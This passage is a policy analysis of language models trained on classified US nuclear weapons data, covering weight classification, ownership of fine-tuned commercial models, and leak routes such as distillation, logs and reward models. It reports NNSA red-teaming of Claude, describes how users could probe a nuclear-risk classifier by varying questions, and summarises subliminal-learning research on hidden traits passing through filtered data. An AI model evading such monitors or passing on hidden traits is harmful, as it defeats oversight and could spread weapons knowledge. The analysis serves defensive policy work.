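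Classification guides are also harder to apply to weights. A reviewer can check whether a code's tables include a material property listed in a guide, but can check weights only by questioning the model and judging its answers. The rules also limit derivative classifiers to subjects in which they have expertise. A specialist in one material might be able to review that material's data tables, but a model trained on a broad archive would require specialists in design, manufacturing, use control and other fields, who would still have no complete list of its contents to divide among themselves.

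The department could avoid some of this work by classifying weights according to their origin. A guide could direct laboratories to treat any model trained on Secret RD as Secret RD until the department decided otherwise. This would be a blanket rule like the LASNEX decision, but it would keep material secret instead of releasing it. It would classify some models that had retained nothing classified, which is reasonable while nobody can reliably tell which models those are.

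### Comparing weights with unreviewed output

The 1995 definition of PARD fits weights well in some respects. A training run on a classified computer produces a large volume of numbers, and a reviewer cannot readily tell whether they reveal anything classified. The part about low density fits less well. An ordinary model trained on a few classified reports might contain only a little RD among a great deal of public knowledge, but an adapter trained only on warhead reports could contain much more for its size. A laboratory could not show that the density was low, because nobody knows how to count the classified facts in a set of weights.

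PARD's looser handling would also be much riskier for a model. A thief with thousands of pages of printouts had to find the important numbers and work out what they meant. An expert could do this, but it took time and knowledge. Someone with a trained model can ask for the information in plain English, and the model may find and explain it. The defence lawyers' argument that the secrets were buried in harmless data would be even weaker for a model, because users can ask it questions about that data.

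PARD's final rules would not have allowed this treatment anyway. Weights are useful only in electronic form, and the 1999 manual required such electronic data to be protected as Secret RD. Today's rule for working papers suits an unreviewed model better, but its 180-day limit creates a practical problem. Further training would restart the 180 days, so a laboratory that kept updating a model could postpone the review for as long as the model stayed with the group that made it. Once training stopped, the laboratory would have to complete a review for which no reliable method exists.

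Weights are more like unreviewed output than like a design code in how hard it is to decide whether they are classified. For protecting weights, however, the code is the better precedent and should take priority, because people can run weights to obtain information as well as read them. A laboratory should therefore guard a model trained on classified nuclear weapons data as closely as a design code that contains the same information, and should not rely on the large number of weights to hide any of it.

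## Who owns a commercial model fine-tuned on classified data

The weapons laboratories largely wrote their own design codes, so they rarely had to negotiate with a supplier over who could copy or change them. With a commercial model, a company trains the base model at its own expense, and the government then fine-tunes it on classified data that most of the company's staff are not allowed to see. Both have a claim on the resulting model. Even if a contract named one of them as the owner, it could leave open who may keep, copy or transfer the model.

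### The NNSA's request and the Amazon pilot

On 1 December 2025, a week after President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the NNSA asked companies, universities and others how it could use advanced AI in its classified work. Its announcement (NNSA, 2025) listed faster development of nuclear weapons among the aims. According to HigherGov's *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025), a summary on a procurement website, the agency wanted to hear about fine-tuning and training models in classified settings, and about combining general-purpose models with specialized ones that use its own data. It also asked how to structure partnerships and what a complete system would cost. Such a request does not commit anyone to buy or sell anything.

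It is less certain that the NNSA asked who should own the results. Neither HigherGov's summary nor the summaries on a second procurement site, Sweetspot's *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security*, mention patents or data rights. *Despite the national security framing, the NNSA RFI contains multiple elements*, a post that ChatGPT-5.1 wrote in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, reports that the request did ask about invention, data and patent rights, to support "AI dominance for agile deterrence".

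This account is probably right, although a chatbot is a poor source. In November, the Department of Energy's science computing program had issued a similar request, *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025). The program asked which invention and data rights for the government, laboratories and partners "would best promote AI dominance", and whether the department's standard terms were a barrier. The newsletter's phrase looks like the NNSA's adaptation of that question.

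The NNSA started a trial with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, without waiting for the replies. FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* quotes an agency spokesperson describing the "AWS Genesis Demonstrator" as a way to "rapidly validate core AI concepts" in a classified cloud. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA explores pilot project with AWS for Genesis, fed spending site says* (2026) reports that the agency awarded the contract without competition. The contract is worth at least $10 million and up to $30.7 million, and it runs to January 2027 with a possible extension to January 2029. When the NNSA announced its AWS cloud for Restricted Data (RD) in June 2026, it did not say who would own a model trained there.

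AWS offers models that belong to different companies, so choosing AWS does not settle the question of ownership. Amazon lists its own Nova models, Anthropic's Claude and several open-weight models for federal customers, along with tools for training and customizing models. If the NNSA fine-tuned Nova, Amazon would both host the model and own the base model. If it fine-tuned Claude, Amazon would be the host and Anthropic would own the base model. With an open-weight model, the agency could keep its own copy and move it elsewhere.

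### The Pentagon plan

Under the Defense Department's plan, AI companies would train copies of their models in accredited data centers. The department would still own the data, though company employees with clearances might see it in rare cases. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces part of the original report, which MIT Technology Review published in March 2026. These details come from an unnamed defense official and two people familiar with such operations. The department did not comment.

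Fine-tuning a commercial model on classified data would be a new kind of arrangement. According to The Decoder, earlier contracts covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data. Engadget describes the department as the "only owner" of any data used for training. That is different from owning the trained copy, and the published accounts of the plan do not identify the copy's owner.

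### Rights in the base weights and the data

A company that keeps its base weights private can protect them as a trade secret for as long as their secrecy gives them value and the company takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Copyright protection is less certain because US copyright requires human authorship and an automated process sets the weights. People choose the training data and design the process, but it is unsettled whether those choices are enough to count as authorship. The company therefore has good reason to rely on secrecy and on its contract with the customer.

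Ownership of classified data is also loosely defined. Federal employees' official writings have no US copyright, and nobody can copyright a fact. Private contractors run the weapons laboratories, and reports by their employees can be copyrighted, subject to the contractors' agreements with the government. A weapons archive may also contain drawings that include suppliers' trade secrets. When the Pentagon insists on keeping ownership of its data, it mainly means that it will decide who uses the data and for what.

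Limits on reuse may therefore matter more than who formally owns the model. An April 2025 procurement memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-22, requires agencies' contracts to permanently bar suppliers from using non-public government inputs and outputs to train publicly or commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. However, the memorandum exempts AI bought as part of a national security system, which a classified weapons model would almost certainly be. Secrecy law would already forbid a company from putting RD into a commercial product, but it might not cover unclassified test results or what the company learned about fine-tuning its model, so the NNSA would need a contract term for those.

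### Rights in the changed weights

Federal contracts usually give the government a licence to software rather than ownership, and how broad the licence is depends largely on who paid for development. Under the long-standing clause for civilian agencies, the government gets unlimited rights in most data and software first produced under the contract, so it can copy, change and distribute them for any purpose. Software that a company developed at its own expense comes with restricted rights, which generally let the agency run it on the computers it was bought for, keep backups and modify it. If the agency combines it with other software, the portions that include the company's work stay restricted.

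Defense contracts have an intermediate category for software developed with mixed funding, called government purpose rights. These let the department share the software with other contractors for government work but not for commercial use, and they normally become unlimited after five years. For commercial software, agencies generally accept the supplier's standard licence if it meets their needs and complies with federal law. A commercial language model would probably be supplied under such a licence, which could matter more than any of the standard government contract clauses.

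The funding rules work best when people can separate the parts of a product. If a company writes one module and the government pays for another, each can have its own rights. Fine-tuning doesn't leave separate parts. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.53 afterward:

changed weight = base weight + change = 0.50 + 0.03 = 0.53

Suppose fine-tuning on classified data changes one of the model's weights from 0.50 to 0.53. The company paid for the original 0.50 and the government paid for the 0.03 change, but the fine-tuned model's file contains only 0.53. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones recovers the changes, so a contract could assign those changes to the government. The government would then own a file of small adjustments that does nothing without the company's base model.

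The laboratories' contracts give the government a stronger claim to new work. The Department of Energy (2021) lists "Rights in Data-Technology Transfer" among the clauses for an NNSA contract. Under the standard version of this clause, the government owns the technical data and software that the contractor first produces under the contract. If laboratory staff trained a model from scratch, the government would have a strong claim to all of it. If they fine-tuned a company's model, the government would have a good claim to the changes. But the laboratory's contract cannot transfer ownership of base weights that belong to a company outside the contract.

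### Possession and control of Restricted Data

An organization that holds a copy of a fine-tuned model may not own any part of it. Fortune reported that, before the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, Palantir and AWS operated the software platforms and cloud services that hosted Anthropic's Claude on the department's classified networks. The NNSA's position is even more complicated because private contractors run its laboratories. A fine-tuned model could be stored on Amazon's drives and managed day to day by a laboratory contractor, while containing base weights from a third company and secrets that the government controls.

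The Atomic Energy Act's restrictions on RD apply no matter who owns the document or drive. A company that owns a drive with RD on it has no right to read the contents unless its employees have the necessary clearances and need to know, and it cannot sell the drive to another company. But the government does not own everything that accompanies the secrets it controls. If a classified report includes a supplier's copyrighted diagram, for example, classification does not transfer the copyright to the Energy Department.

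### Patents on what the model helps to invent

A company is unlikely to patent a model's weights, because a patent requires a public description and the company wants secrecy. Patent law matters more for inventions that people make with the model's help. Under section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act, nobody can patent an invention that is useful solely in an atomic weapon. A patent on an invention that also has other uses gives no rights over its use in such a weapon. Anyone who makes an invention useful in an atomic weapon must report it to the department within 180 days, unless they apply for a patent in that time. In some of these cases, inventors can apply for compensation or an award.

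If someone working under a contract with the department invents something useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy, Section 152 gives the invention to the government unless the government waives its claim. Suppose an engineer at a laboratory uses a fine-tuned model to devise a new component. If the component is useful only in a warhead, neither the engineer nor the model's supplier can patent it. If it is a heat-resistant coating that would also suit a jet engine, a patent may be possible, and the contract would help determine who gets it.

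Laboratory contracts also provide for this. *970.5227-12 Patent rights* (2024), a clause for companies that run Energy Department or NNSA facilities under a patent waiver, puts "exceptional circumstance" inventions in a separate category. An AI supplier might still try to use its licence to claim a share of inventions. The department would have good reason to refuse, because it would otherwise have to negotiate over components that the supplier's lawyers might not be cleared to see.

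### A closed model fine-tuned on Restricted Data

Take a closed commercial model with 70 billion parameters. Its supplier lets Los Alamos install a copy, and the laboratory fine-tunes all the weights on 0.6 GB of reports containing Secret RD. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the estimate by Morris and colleagues for small models, the file could hold:

70 billion × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 31.5 GB

Even if the model stored every word of the reports, they would fill about 2 percent of that capacity (0.6 ÷ 31.5). This is a crude measure, but nearly all of the model's general ability, including its grammar, programming and basic physics, would come from the company's training, so on any ordinary view the company made most of the model.

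If the weights reveal even one Secret RD fact, the whole file needs protection as Secret RD. The company could hold a copy only at a facility approved for such material, with cleared staff and an authorized task that required it. It could not take the file back to its own offices, examine how the training had changed its model, or use the changed weights in its next product. It would keep the original base model and could still sell it.

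The government could keep the fine-tuned weights but might not be allowed to do much with them. If the licence permitted only one fine-tuning run and use on one system at Los Alamos, the laboratory might need the company's consent to compress the weights, train them again or send a copy to Livermore, which a different contractor runs. Commercial terms also often forbid customers to use a model's outputs to train a competing model. Unless the contract made an exception, this could prevent the laboratory from distilling the model into a smaller one, even for internal use.

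Joint training would need particularly broad permission from the model's supplier, because a run like Chandler's, with eight rounds and three laboratories, would transfer the weights 48 times. The memorandum among the laboratories' executives allows such exchanges, but it could not give the laboratories rights that the supplier had kept.

If the government exceeded its licence, the company would probably get money rather than the fine-tuned weights. Federal law lets the owner of a patent or copyright sue the United States for compensation over unauthorised use, but not for an order to stop it. For a trade secret, the company might sue for breach of contract or argue that the government had taken its property. Its lawyers would have to prove what the laboratory did with weights that most of them could not inspect. The company has more power before delivery, when it can refuse to hand over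 the original weights, and it can also refuse to supply the next version.

### Open-weight models and adapters

The Chandler team avoided many of these problems by starting with Meta's Llama 3. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets users copy, modify and distribute the model for free. Between Meta and the user, the user owns its modifications and Meta keeps its rights in the original. Three laboratories can therefore exchange the weights without asking Meta's permission for each copy.

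The Llama licence requires anyone who distributes a model built from Llama to include the licence and put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. Whether sending weights from one NNSA laboratory to another counts as distribution is debatable. The accompanying use policy is a more serious constraint because it prohibits military and nuclear applications. Meta announced in November 2024 that US agencies and contractors could use Llama for national security work, so the laboratories presumably rely on that permission. If a user breaches the licence, Meta can end it and require the user to delete the Llama materials. A laboratory that planned to depend on a Llama model for years would be wise to get the permission in a signed agreement.

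A laboratory that fine-tuned Llama on classified data would have to guard the result as closely as a fine-tuned closed model, even though Llama's base weights are public. Meta would have no right to see the classified version. It would also have little reason to restrict copies within the weapons complex, because it has no secret in the base weights to protect. A laboratory may still want a closed model because it performs better.

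An adapter makes ownership easier to divide. The laboratory trains the adapter, so the government can own it while the company keeps the base model. The adapter also counts as a separate part under the defense rules on funding. But the government would still need permission to keep using the exact base model it trained the adapter for. If the company withdrew that version, the government would still own the adapter but could no longer lawfully run it.

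Who holds the adapter depends on how the laboratory trains it. In its November request, the Energy Department asked whether partners could fine-tune models through the companies' existing programming interfaces. With such an interface, a customer submits training data and the provider's system changes the model, often without giving the customer any weights. In a classified cloud, the government might own an adapter without having a copy. It could avoid this by requiring the host to deliver the adapter file after each training run.

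| | Closed model, all weights fine-tuned | Llama, all weights fine-tuned | Closed model with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights in the base weights | Company | Meta, with a public licence | Company |
| Rights in the changes | Depends on the contract | The user that makes them | Easy to assign to the government |
| What may be classified | Entire altered model | Entire altered model | Adapter, and the base while combined with it |
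| Copying between laboratories | Needs the company's permission | Generally allowed | Needs permission for the base |
| If the supplier withdraws its permission | Laboratory may have to stop using the model | Laboratory may have to stop using the model, though Meta must first show a breach | Adapter needs the same base, or retraining for another |

### What each side would want from a contract

AI companies have legitimate reasons to restrict copies of their models. The base weights are their main product, and every extra installation gives a thief another target. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that combining private AI development with the laboratories makes intellectual property theft more consequential and spreads sensitive data among organizations with uneven security. A company may also want to limit what customers do with its model, and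 it cannot easily check compliance inside a classified facility.

Such limits can end the relationship. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Defense Department signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks on 1 May 2026. The department left out Anthropic because of their dispute over safety restrictions on military use. A department that uses a model only to answer questions can switch to another with some disruption. If the Defense Department had fine-tuned Claude on classified files, it might have had to repeat the training on another company's model and test the replacement from the beginning.

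The NNSA has more reason than most customers to want lasting rights. Weapons stay in service for decades, and engineers may need to reproduce an old analysis to understand a past decision. The agency also has to move work among laboratories and plants, and sometimes replaces the contractors that run them. A licence that ended when a contractor's agreement ended, or when the supplier changed its policy, would be a poor basis for this work.

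The NNSA may struggle to get better terms. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, NNSA head Brandon Williams describes the agency as the leading customer for high-performance computing over the past 30 years. In AI, private investment far exceeds the government's. "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace — set the terms," he said. He was arguing for faster procurement, not for giving up rights in models, but a smaller customer in a hurry has less room to insist on those rights. In return for better terms, the NNSA can offer data and weapons specialists that companies cannot find anywhere else.

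The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* recommends basing the government's rights on the percentage of public investment. This might work well for science models, which were the subject of the request it answered, but it would give odd results for a weapons model. If a company spent $990 million on the base model and the government spent $10 million on fine-tuning (both figures are invented), the public share would be 1 percent, yet the government needs full control of the classified copy however little it spent on the training.

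The most detailed public terms are in the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), which the department posted in July for Genesis projects in science and energy. Each agreement includes either an "open" or a "proprietary" set of data rights. The company must warrant, to the best of its knowledge, that its data and "AI Artifacts" do not infringe anyone else's rights. That could be difficult for a company building on a model whose developer used pirated books. The partners divide their intellectual property in a separate project agreement, which may include an "AI Bridge Agreement" with an Energy Department or NNSA laboratory. Under the *FFDG Prime Contract* for Fermilab, a physics laboratory, the laboratory's own data-rights clause applies along with any rights in the bridge agreement.

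These samples would need substantial changes for work with RD, but they are more informative than the public record of the classified projects. The price and length of the AWS pilot are public, as is the Llama licence. However, the published accounts of the pilot, OpenAI's installation at Los Alamos and the Pentagon's plan do not give the terms covering modified weights.

A reasonable contract would leave the company its base model and commercial business and give the government permanent rights to keep, run, copy and modify the delivered version within the nuclear weapons complex. The company could charge for those rights and forbid use outside the complex. The company should also agree in advance that it will never get the altered weights back, even if it ends the licence or the government stops paying.

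## How classified knowledge could reach commercial models

A contract can bar a company from taking back model weights that the government has trained on classified data, but information can also leave a classified facility in test scores, error reports or people's memories. The NNSA has already deliberately shared some of its weapons experts' knowledge with a commercial AI company, Anthropic, when the two worked on software that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons.

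### The NNSA and Anthropic classifier

In April 2024, NNSA specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, attacking the model to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

After a year of these tests, Anthropic and the NNSA started to build a defence. According to Anthropic, the NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a possible attempt to develop a weapon from a discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the contents with the company. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones.

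Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA had to keep some of its information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

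In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. All the errors were therefore missed detections, which makes it possible to work out the mix of prompts:

share of concerning prompts = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless prompts would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of those 80 (0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09). Real conversations about nuclear subjects are mostly harmless, so even a low error rate could make most flags wrong.

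By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited amount of Claude traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. It raised false alarms, for instance when events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second program that summarizes several flagged conversations together identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

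Nothing public suggests that the NNSA gave Anthropic any weapons data. The agency gave the company a list and a set of judgements on artificial prompts. If each judgement was a yes or no, 300 of them contain at most 300 bits of information, or less than 40 bytes. But even one judgement can disclose a secret if the prompt already states it and the answer confirms it, so the NNSA would have needed to review the prompts as carefully as the list.

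It is unclear whether the work continued in 2026. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out, because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The ban may have exceptions, since in May The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relayed a report that the White House had approved continued supply to the National Security Agency, a separate agency from the NNSA. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced the outcome of the review. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but it would need the agency to update the indicators or check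 new labels against classified knowledge.

### Reuse of a classified checkpoint

The simplest accident would be building a commercial model from the wrong checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. Developers often start a new model from an old checkpoint. If engineers mistakenly picked one that had been trained on classified data, the commercial model could start out with Restricted Data (RD) in its weights. As the tests on Meditron showed, further training would not reliably remove it.

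No such mix-up is publicly known at a weapons laboratory. Separation is the main barrier, because a company cannot accidentally reuse a file that never leaves a classified system such as the NNSA's Amazon cloud. According to FedScoop, NNSA head Brandon Williams compared AI to a river with industry in the fastest water, and said that agencies have to keep pace with it. That would mean frequently delivering new models to classified systems, but nothing would need to be sent back to the companies.

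A company could add its own check by keeping a list of the cryptographic hashes of every checkpoint it has made for commercial use, and refusing to start training from any file not on the list. Anyone who brought back a classified checkpoint by mistake and tried to train from it would get an error message. The company would not need to know anything about the classified file, not even its hash.

### Distillation and synthetic data

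In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability without the developer ever seeing the teacher's weights. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that used distillation to train its language model. OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT was one of the teachers.

A weapons laboratory might want to use a nuclear-trained model in a similar way. For example, the model could write practice problems in materials science, which the laboratory could release to a company as training data. A reviewer checking the problems for classified facts might miss some, especially facts that emerge only from a combination of several problems. The company's model could also copy the nuclear-trained model's mistakes. Even text with no visible connection to a subject can change how a model trained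 on it behaves.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any answer containing anything but numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. In a version of the experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the original model chose cats in 3.1 percent of its answers, a student of an ordinary teacher in 2.9 percent, and a student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1 percent.

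Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models made from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their theoretical explanation is that the same weights affect many behaviours. When a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small training step toward the teacher's outputs on one subject also tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved.

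An invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 1. The model's number output is 2*a* + *b*, and its liking for cats is *a*. Training the teacher to like cats raises its *a* to 1.2, which also raises its number output from 3 to 3.4. The student starts with both weights at 1 and learns only that the output should be 3.4. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so *a* moves twice as far as *b*:

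2 × (1 + 0.16) + (1 + 0.08) = 3.4

The student's preference for cats rose from 1 to 1.16, although its training data contained only a number. In a model with a different base, the weights that affect numbers might have no effect on the preference for cats, or the opposite effect.

Later researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of an adapter. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. With one adapter, the student chose wolves 50.4 percent of the time when the question followed the standard introductory instructions from its training and 12.9 percent of the time without them, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model.

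*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a teacher model's preference could transfer to a student when all the weights of a small model were trained. Transfer also occurred between models with different bases, but was usually much weaker. When the teacher and student shared a base, 97 percent of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points. Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs.

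A government copy of a commercial model and the version sold to the public would have the same base, and subliminal learning works best between models that share one. If a company fine-tuned the public version on text from the government copy, the public version might pick up some of the government copy's traits, even if reviewers had cleared every word. One plausible example is a willingness to discuss weapons, which a laboratory would need in its own copy but the company would not want in a public product.

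An animal preference is very different from a technical fact, however, and no published experiment has shown subliminal learning passing on technical facts. The closest evidence is a test of skills by Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for the teacher. A student from another model family scored 9.5 percent, about the same as its control at 9.3 percent.

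The student could already count letters, though badly. Dubiński and colleagues also tested a task entirely new to it, an arbitrary mathematical function that turns four numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the function, and its predictions then accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the results. The predictions of a student trained on text from the teacher that was unrelated to the function accounted for 38 percent, compared with 27 percent for a simple straight-line formula fitted directly to examples of the function.

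Parts of a weapons archive are also numerical functions, such as tables of how a material behaves at different temperatures and pressures, so this experiment is a reason for caution. But the student approximated the function poorly, and needed the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible tokens at each position to do even that. A student trained only on the teacher's words learned to answer with four numbers but learned nothing about which four. Released documents contain only words, so a laboratory would block the stronger effect by withholding the probabilities.

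Filtering the text offers less protection. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, note that none of the filters that researchers had tested could reliably detect or remove a hidden bias in training data, even when the people using them knew what to look for. Their own method for identifying the topic of the bias scored 0.83 when they knew which teacher model had produced the data and 0.46 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It would be safer to bar companies from training commercial models on any output of a nuclear-trained model, whatever the text looks like. If the government wanted an exception, it could at least require the commercial model to be built on a different base model from the nuclear-trained one.

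### Logs and error reports

Commercial software usually sends its supplier a report when something goes wrong. A classified network is cut off from the internet, so someone may instead copy the report onto a disk and take it out so that the supplier's engineers can learn about the fault. The report may include a memory dump, a copy of what was in the machine's memory when the program failed, which can contain the user's prompt and any documents the system had retrieved. If the supplier stores the report with its other records and later draws training data from them, the classified text could end up in a commercial model's weights.

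There is no public report of this happening with a language model at a weapons laboratory, and it is fairly easy to prevent. Laboratory staff can reproduce the fault with harmless text and send that to the supplier. If the fault occurs only with classified text, the supplier can send a cleared engineer to the machine.

Unclassified systems may be a bigger risk because they are always connected to the supplier. When the ban on Anthropic began, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An engineer who would never paste a classified report into such a system might still include a classified fact when describing a problem in their own words. The company's servers would then hold RD. A contract can forbid the company to train on the conversation, but the company would still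 need to remove the RD from its logs and backups.

Anthropic's classifier could complicate the cleanup. It might correctly flag the engineer's conversation as a technical discussion of nuclear weapons, and the system would then produce a summary for further review. That summary might copy the secret and expose it to employees without clearances. A laboratory that uses commercial models on unclassified networks would want to agree beforehand on whom the company should call in such a case and what the company's staff should not read.

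### Reward models and test results

A reward model scores another model's answers. Developers often train it on human ratings and use its scores to improve a chatbot. If physicists with security clearances rated answers about weapons, the reward model could learn some of what they know, and a company that used it to train a commercial model would reward answers for matching classified information.

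Scores can reveal a lot of information. If the correct value of some quantity is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the reward model shows whether each guess is too high or too low, ten well-chosen guesses are enough to find it, because each one halves the possibilities and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Learning takes many more guesses when scores show only whether a guess is exactly right, which is why reinforcement learning taught an adapter none of Tan and colleagues' eight-digit numbers. The danger is greatest for answers that a commercial model already gives some of the time, such as the right choice among a few well-known options.

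Test results pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security told the Energy Department to seek the ability to test AI models for nuclear risks, including with classified tests that could use RD. A company would want to know how its model did, but a list of right and wrong answers could confirm classified facts one by one. A single overall score would reveal very little about any one question.

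A company can also learn more about the test each time it submits a model. If it submits 64 versions and releases the one with the best score, its choice can pass on up to 6 bits of information about the test (2⁶ = 64). That is usually harmless, but a company that submits a new version every day for a year and sees detailed results for each one learns much more. The government can limit the number of submissions and report only broad results, such as whether a model scores above a threshold. Any reward model trained by cleared experts should stay on the classified side.

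The classifier has a similar weakness. If it blocked flagged questions, a user could vary a question until it was no longer blocked, and gradually work out which details the NNSA considers important. But Anthropic described it as a monitoring tool, so users might not know it had flagged them. Anthropic also planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a company that used the indicators to block answers would make them easier to discover.

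### What cleared staff remember

One of the cleared OpenAI researchers who advise the weapons laboratories might see a classified model fail, learn that a certain kind of data fixed the problem, and later suggest training a commercial model on similar public data. The researcher could do this without mentioning a secret or even realizing they had used one.

Secrets in people's heads are an old problem. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American*. In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, objected to it, and the magazine stopped the presses, changed the article and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

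Cleared employees must keep classified information secret even after they leave a project, and the government can review what they want to publish. But a decision to train a model on more metallurgy papers produces no comparable text for the government to review. A company can reduce the risk by keeping its cleared staff away from commercial training in related subjects, but specialists are scarce, and the company may have assigned them to the government project precisely because they work on its best models. There is no public evidence that classified knowledge has reached a commercial model in this way, and such evidence would be very hard to find.

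### The Progressive case and independent derivation

A commercial model could piece together an accurate classified fact from public sources, as the journalist Howard Morland did in the 1970s, but people would suspect a leak. Morland had no clearance when the magazine *The Progressive* commissioned him to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. During his research, he got a congressman, Ronald Dellums, to send the Energy Department a series of questions about plutonium, and the department classified the questions.

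In his article, Morland claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The department said the article contained RD, even though he had compiled it from public sources, and sued to stop publication. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary injunction on 28 March 1979. He held one public hearing and one closed hearing. Morland and his editors could not attend the closed hearing because they refused the required clearances, which would have limited what they could write. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended, but were forbidden to tell their clients what they had heard. While the case was on appeal, others independently published similar information. The magazine printed the article after the government dropped the case as moot, so the appeal never settled whether the government can suppress RD that a private person has worked out.

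Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise about nuclear weapons "security theater". AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarizes her argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so Anthropic's classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her point holds for secrets that nobody could infer, such as the exact dimensions of a particular warhead part. It is weaker for general principles, which Morland worked out without access to secrets, and a model can read far more public material than he could.

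To tell whether an answer leaked from classified work or the commercial model worked it out independently, investigators could first ask the same question of an older version, from before the company had any contact with classified work. If the older version gives the same answer, a leak is unlikely. If it does not, the newer version may still just be better at reasoning, so investigators would also need to search the newer version's training data for public sources.

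A typing error from a 1960s report or an arbitrary part number in a model's answer would be stronger evidence of a leak than a correct physical principle, which can be derived independently. Laboratories could make leaks easier to detect by planting invented details in their classified training data. If one of these were a random eight-digit number that appeared nowhere else, a commercial model would have about a 1 in 90 million chance of producing it by coincidence in a single guess. Failing to find the number would be much weaker evidence that nothing had leaked, because a real secret could pass through an employee's memory or a reward model without it.

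If the company has kept the weights from before and after a suspicious training run, it can also compare them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the traits students had picked up could be identified from their adapters alone, without the training data. Finding a particular technical fact in the weights would be much harder.

A full investigation needs someone who can compare the model's answer with the classified record, and a company's staff normally cannot. If a cleared reviewer finds a match, telling the company may disclose RD, because it confirms one of many plausible answers. Like Morland, the company might have to defend itself without hearing the evidence.

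Even a request to remove an answer can give it away. Suppose that 1 in 100 of a model's statements about weapons is correct, and that the government objects to 90 percent of the correct ones and 1 percent of the wrong ones. (These figures are invented.) After an objection, the chance that the statement is correct is:

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%

The objection raises the chance from 1 percent to nearly half. The government could avoid this by asking companies to block whole subjects, including much that is wrong or harmless, and by refusing to comment on individual answers. The NNSA's indicators for Anthropic work similarly, describing the kind of conversation to look for without confirming what any model has said.

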